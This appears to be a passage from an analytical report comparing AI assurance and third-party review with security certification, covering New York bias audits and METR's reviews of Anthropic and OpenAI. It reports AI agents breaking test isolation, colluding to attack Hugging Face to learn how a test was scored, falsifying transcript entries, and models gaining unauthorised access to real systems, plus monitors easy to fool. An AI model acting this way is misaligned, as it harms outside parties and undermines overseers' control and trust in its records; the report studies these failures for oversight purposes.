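| EU reports on high-risk systems | National authority | A notified body can suspend or withdraw it, if the system needed one |
| EU reports on powerful general-purpose models | AI Office | There is none, but the AI Office can restrict the model |
| California's incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | There is none |
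| Whistleblowers | The employer or a regulator | Nothing directly |
| FTC investigations | FTC | Nothing directly, but an order can require new assessments |
| Insurance claims | The insurer | Nothing directly, but the insurer can raise the price or refuse cover |

Only the first row leads back to a certifier. Under the AI Act, a provider that finds its high-risk system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must inform the authorities and the notified body that certified the system. Notified bodies must also tell each other about certificates they have refused or withdrawn, so that a provider can't simply take a rejected system to another one. But most high-risk systems won't have a notified body. If Tarn's recruitment tool turned out to reject qualified women, the authority could order Tarn to fix or withdraw it, and Tarn would then assess the repaired version itself.

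A failure doesn't reliably trigger a review of a voluntary certificate either. The rulebook for ISO certifiers lets them audit a client at short notice after a complaint, but a certifier may never hear about an incident that the client reported confidentially to a regulator. Regulators could forward each report about a certified system to the certifier and its accreditation body. The certifier would then have, say, 60 days to re-examine the system and announce publicly whether the certificate still stands.

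## What the first AI audits and outside reviews found

A few results from AI assurance can now be compared with those of security certification. The oldest come from New York City, where employers have had to publish yearly bias audits of their hiring tools since July 2023. The most informative are from 2026, when outside researchers examined how two leading AI companies assess and contain their own models.

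### New York's missing bias audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for the documents the law requires. The students found bias audits from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13.

The researchers couldn't show that any of the other employers had broken the law. Employers have to publish an audit only if the tool largely replaces human judgement, for example because its score counts for more than any other factor. Each employer decides whether its tool does that, and doesn't have to tell anyone what it decided. The share of covered employers that published an audit would be 90% if the law covered 20 of the 391, but 9% if it covered 200. The researchers called this "null compliance", because an employer with no audit on its website could be breaking the law or could be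 using a tool that the law doesn't cover.

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, the level below which American regulators often suspect discrimination. The tools may well have been fair, but if an employer got a bad ratio and stopped using the tool, or decided that the law had never covered it, the public wouldn't see the result.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department mostly waited for complaints and had received two in two years. The low number isn't surprising, since applicants who never get a notice have no reason to think a tool was used. About three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline also failed to reach the right place.

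The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. These remain unconfirmed because outsiders still can't see how much weight an employer gives to a tool's score, but the difference suggests that the department's checks weren't very thorough.

SK Telecom's certificate did not cover its most sensitive servers, and New York's law lets an employer exclude an entire tool from its audit. A simple fix would be to require every large employer to file a short statement saying whether it uses a covered tool, uses one it considers exempt (and why), or uses none. The city could then check the claims of employers that now say nothing.

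### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic published its latest risk report on 14 August 2026, covering its models as of 15 July. The company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on goals its developers didn't intend) from "very low" in February to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

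The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) resembles a safety case. Its main claims are that the models probably don't have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. Anthropic is less sure of its safeguards. It considers itself only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had hidden misalignment that affected its behaviour everywhere. It also admits that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The report includes a review by Claude, but this is not an independent check because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

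The evaluator METR also reviewed the section. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so they checked its argument but not the company itself. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it but did neither. Its comments led to small changes but didn't alter any of the review's conclusions.

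Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was probably low, as Anthropic had said. But they attributed this mostly to the limits of the models' abilities, and less to the safeguards or to Anthropic's success in training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

A certificate can't express that combination of views. A company that has had no breaches may have good security or may just not have faced a competent attacker, and an auditor who passes it doesn't normally have to say which. The distinction matters a lot here because Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable. If the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, the finding gets weaker with every new model. Anthropic already had a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, by the time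 the review came out on 20 October, 14 weeks after the date the report covered.

The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These led METR's reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without METR's review, people who read only the public report wouldn't have known that it was too reassuring, though they still have to take METR's word for what the examples contained.

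The limits of a model's abilities are also becoming harder to establish. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5, one of the two main models in the August report. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities from the tests alone. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

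A test of an AI model's abilities stops being informative once the model passes most of it, and the evaluator may not have time to write harder tasks before the model's release. Security auditors don't have this problem, because a check such as comparing a staff list with a list of open accounts works as well this year as it did last year.

### More access and more redactions

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would be able to use nearly the same internal tools and systems as its own risk team, on company computers and with desks in its offices. Anthropic would have no veto over the risk analysis they published, according to a Japanese news story, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Jurkovic and colleagues had started their review before the announcement and didn't get this wider access.

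METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) asks how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR saw extensive private data and could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors. The agreement allowed METR to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

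In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

With access to the private report, METR could also compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written internally. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public one, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, it gave a central estimate just under two, said this was more likely to be too high than too low, and added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording is accurate for 1.97, but most readers would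 have imagined a lower figure.

I doubt many readers of SOC 2 reports would learn of a difference between a firm's advertising and its internal memos, because the auditor's opinion doesn't compare the two.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. Roughly 700 then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

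OpenAI had put the agents in separate environments, as the test plan described, but the isolation failed at an internal service they shared, which wasn't designed to keep its users apart. SK Telecom's management network failed in much the same way. An assessor reading the test plan would have found the isolation properly documented, but might have found the gap by trying to pass a message between two agents.

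The test was also faulty. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had been given one of them. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

OpenAI's certificates probably didn't cover the systems where the agents ran. In 2025 its public security pages listed a SOC 2 Type II report and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, among others, for its programming interface and the business versions of ChatGPT. Those descriptions didn't mention internal research or test systems. Unless OpenAI had widened the scope by July 2026, its assessors had no reason to examine those systems. The full scope statements would show whether it had. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate wouldn't have helped much either, because that standard is about management. Hugging Face also advertises a SOC 2 Type II report, but few companies design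 their controls to stop 700 cooperating attackers.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. When the researchers told OpenAI its evidence was incomplete, the company found more, which was a far better response than Capita's to its penetration tests.

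But OpenAI set the scope, which excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans for preventing a repeat. The company could also redact anything non-public. METR's investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside reviews. They say this affected some of their judgements in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

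The evidence was also less reliable than an auditor would like. In around 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified entries, always on a small scale. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI analysts. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models OpenAI had been testing. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that they repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and expressed too much confidence. Companies have faked records in security audits before, but an auditor doesn't usually have to consider whether the system under test has edited its own log, or rely on a copy of that system to read it.

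METR has since called for root-cause investigations after such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work, which could take weeks or months. Six days was enough to establish what the agents did, but not why OpenAI's training had produced agents that would do it. Better barriers may not be enough. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments.

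### Safeguards that didn't cover everything

Some of Anthropic's tests, like OpenAI's, reached the outside world. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. The models gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. All four tests came from the same outside partner.

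In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it found a fourth in a set that the search had missed. Having to give METR complete records exposed the gap in the earlier search, without METR having to find anything itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed. A first scan of some 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed, and the search found nothing else as serious.

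Evaluators can themselves cause accidents. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access, as was its normal practice at the time, and with the model's cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows internet access by default. Penetration testers also cause damage occasionally, but they agree on the targets beforehand and can be expected to stick to them.

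Other gaps would be familiar to any security auditor. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters didn't run on 133 million conversations between its contractors and the models. Anthropic disclosed this in the August risk report. A reviewer could have read about the filters and watched them work on ordinary customers' requests without finding the gap. Sending one forbidden request from a contractor's account would have exposed it on the first day.

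METR had already found something similar in a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start operating without permission, so it looked at the companies' defences as well as the models. David Rein, the tester placed inside Anthropic, found cloud jobs that nobody monitored, overly broad permissions, and monitors that were easy to fool. But Wiblin (2026) explains in *Landmark new METR report* that the models were too bad at key parts of the process to do meaningful damage. Jurkovic and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about Anthropic's July models, some months and at least one model generation later.

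### Two small trials

Few AI systems will ever get this much attention. Two research projects tried out assessments that an ordinary company could use.

The emotion recognition system that Autischer and colleagues certified themselves was part of an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. Their first attempt failed, and they couldn't fix the faults because nobody maintained the software any more. They rebuilt and improved the model, then certified it only for fairness and reliability.

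Running the model exposed uneven performance and weak test procedures that a document review could have missed, much as the test with the flawed online shop exposed the limits of payment card scans. But the version that passed was a reconstruction, and the researchers accept that their rebuilt baseline may have behaved differently from the original in unusual cases. The same people built the system, assessed it and declared that it had passed. They say this isn't legal compliance. Emotion recognition counts as biometric under the EU AI Act, so a provider in their position might need a notified body to do the assessment instead.

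In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed an assessment for outsiders to carry out. It consists of a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions for everyone from managers to the people the system affects, a rubric for scoring the answers and the system's results, and a template for the report. They tried it on a tool that tags business documents at a large company and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. The assessment found problems specific to each tool, and six experienced practitioners thought the approach was sound and usable.

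This evidence is encouraging but limited. The researchers were testing their own method, and the six experts gave opinions on it without using it on a system. Kim and colleagues also say they didn't try to establish whether a better process leads to a better system. Researchers still can't answer that question for ISO/IEC 27001, which is two decades old. For AI assessment, it would be easier to answer now, before thousands of companies adopt a method. Researchers could plant faults in a system, have one team assess it with the method and another without, and count the faults each team finds.

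### What reviewers could see and publish

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessments of the leading AI developers and judged that current practice reached no higher than AAL-1, the lowest of their four assurance levels. METR's work later that year shows that the terms still varied considerably between reviews.

| Published in 2026 | Subject | What METR used | What the developer could do to the text |
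|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August | Attack on Hugging Face | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, six days on site | Redact non-public information |
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of testing | Review and edit it |
| 20 October | Misalignment risk at Anthropic | The company's internal risk report | Veto or redact it |
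| 5 November | AI's effect on Anthropic's research | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information |

The September assessment, by METR (2026), is fairly typical of AAL-1 because it relied mostly on what Anthropic told the evaluators. The November assessment went further, and its access to internal data looks more like AAL-2. But METR could do it only because Anthropic agreed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Zvi (2026) points out that the trust that helps govern the company could have requested an external review but hadn't.

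The reviewers nevertheless gave reasons, stated how much they had seen, and disagreed with the company in public, all of which is rare in certification. In May, METR (2026) published its view that an earlier Anthropic report hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, along with an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. The auditor at ANS Group, by contrast, printed management's excuse for the unsigned handbooks and issued a clean opinion.

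Reviewers sometimes had better access in earlier reviews than in October. In March, Anthropic supplied an unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also drew on both the redacted and unredacted drafts. METR agreed with Anthropic on each occasion, but the checks were not equally thorough, because the October reviewers had only the report itself to go on.

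The reviews also covered very few companies. Four developers took part in METR's pilot, and they were among those with the most to gain from looking responsible. If a developer had refused, there would have been no report on it, and outsiders would have found that as hard to interpret as a missing bias audit on a New York employer's website.
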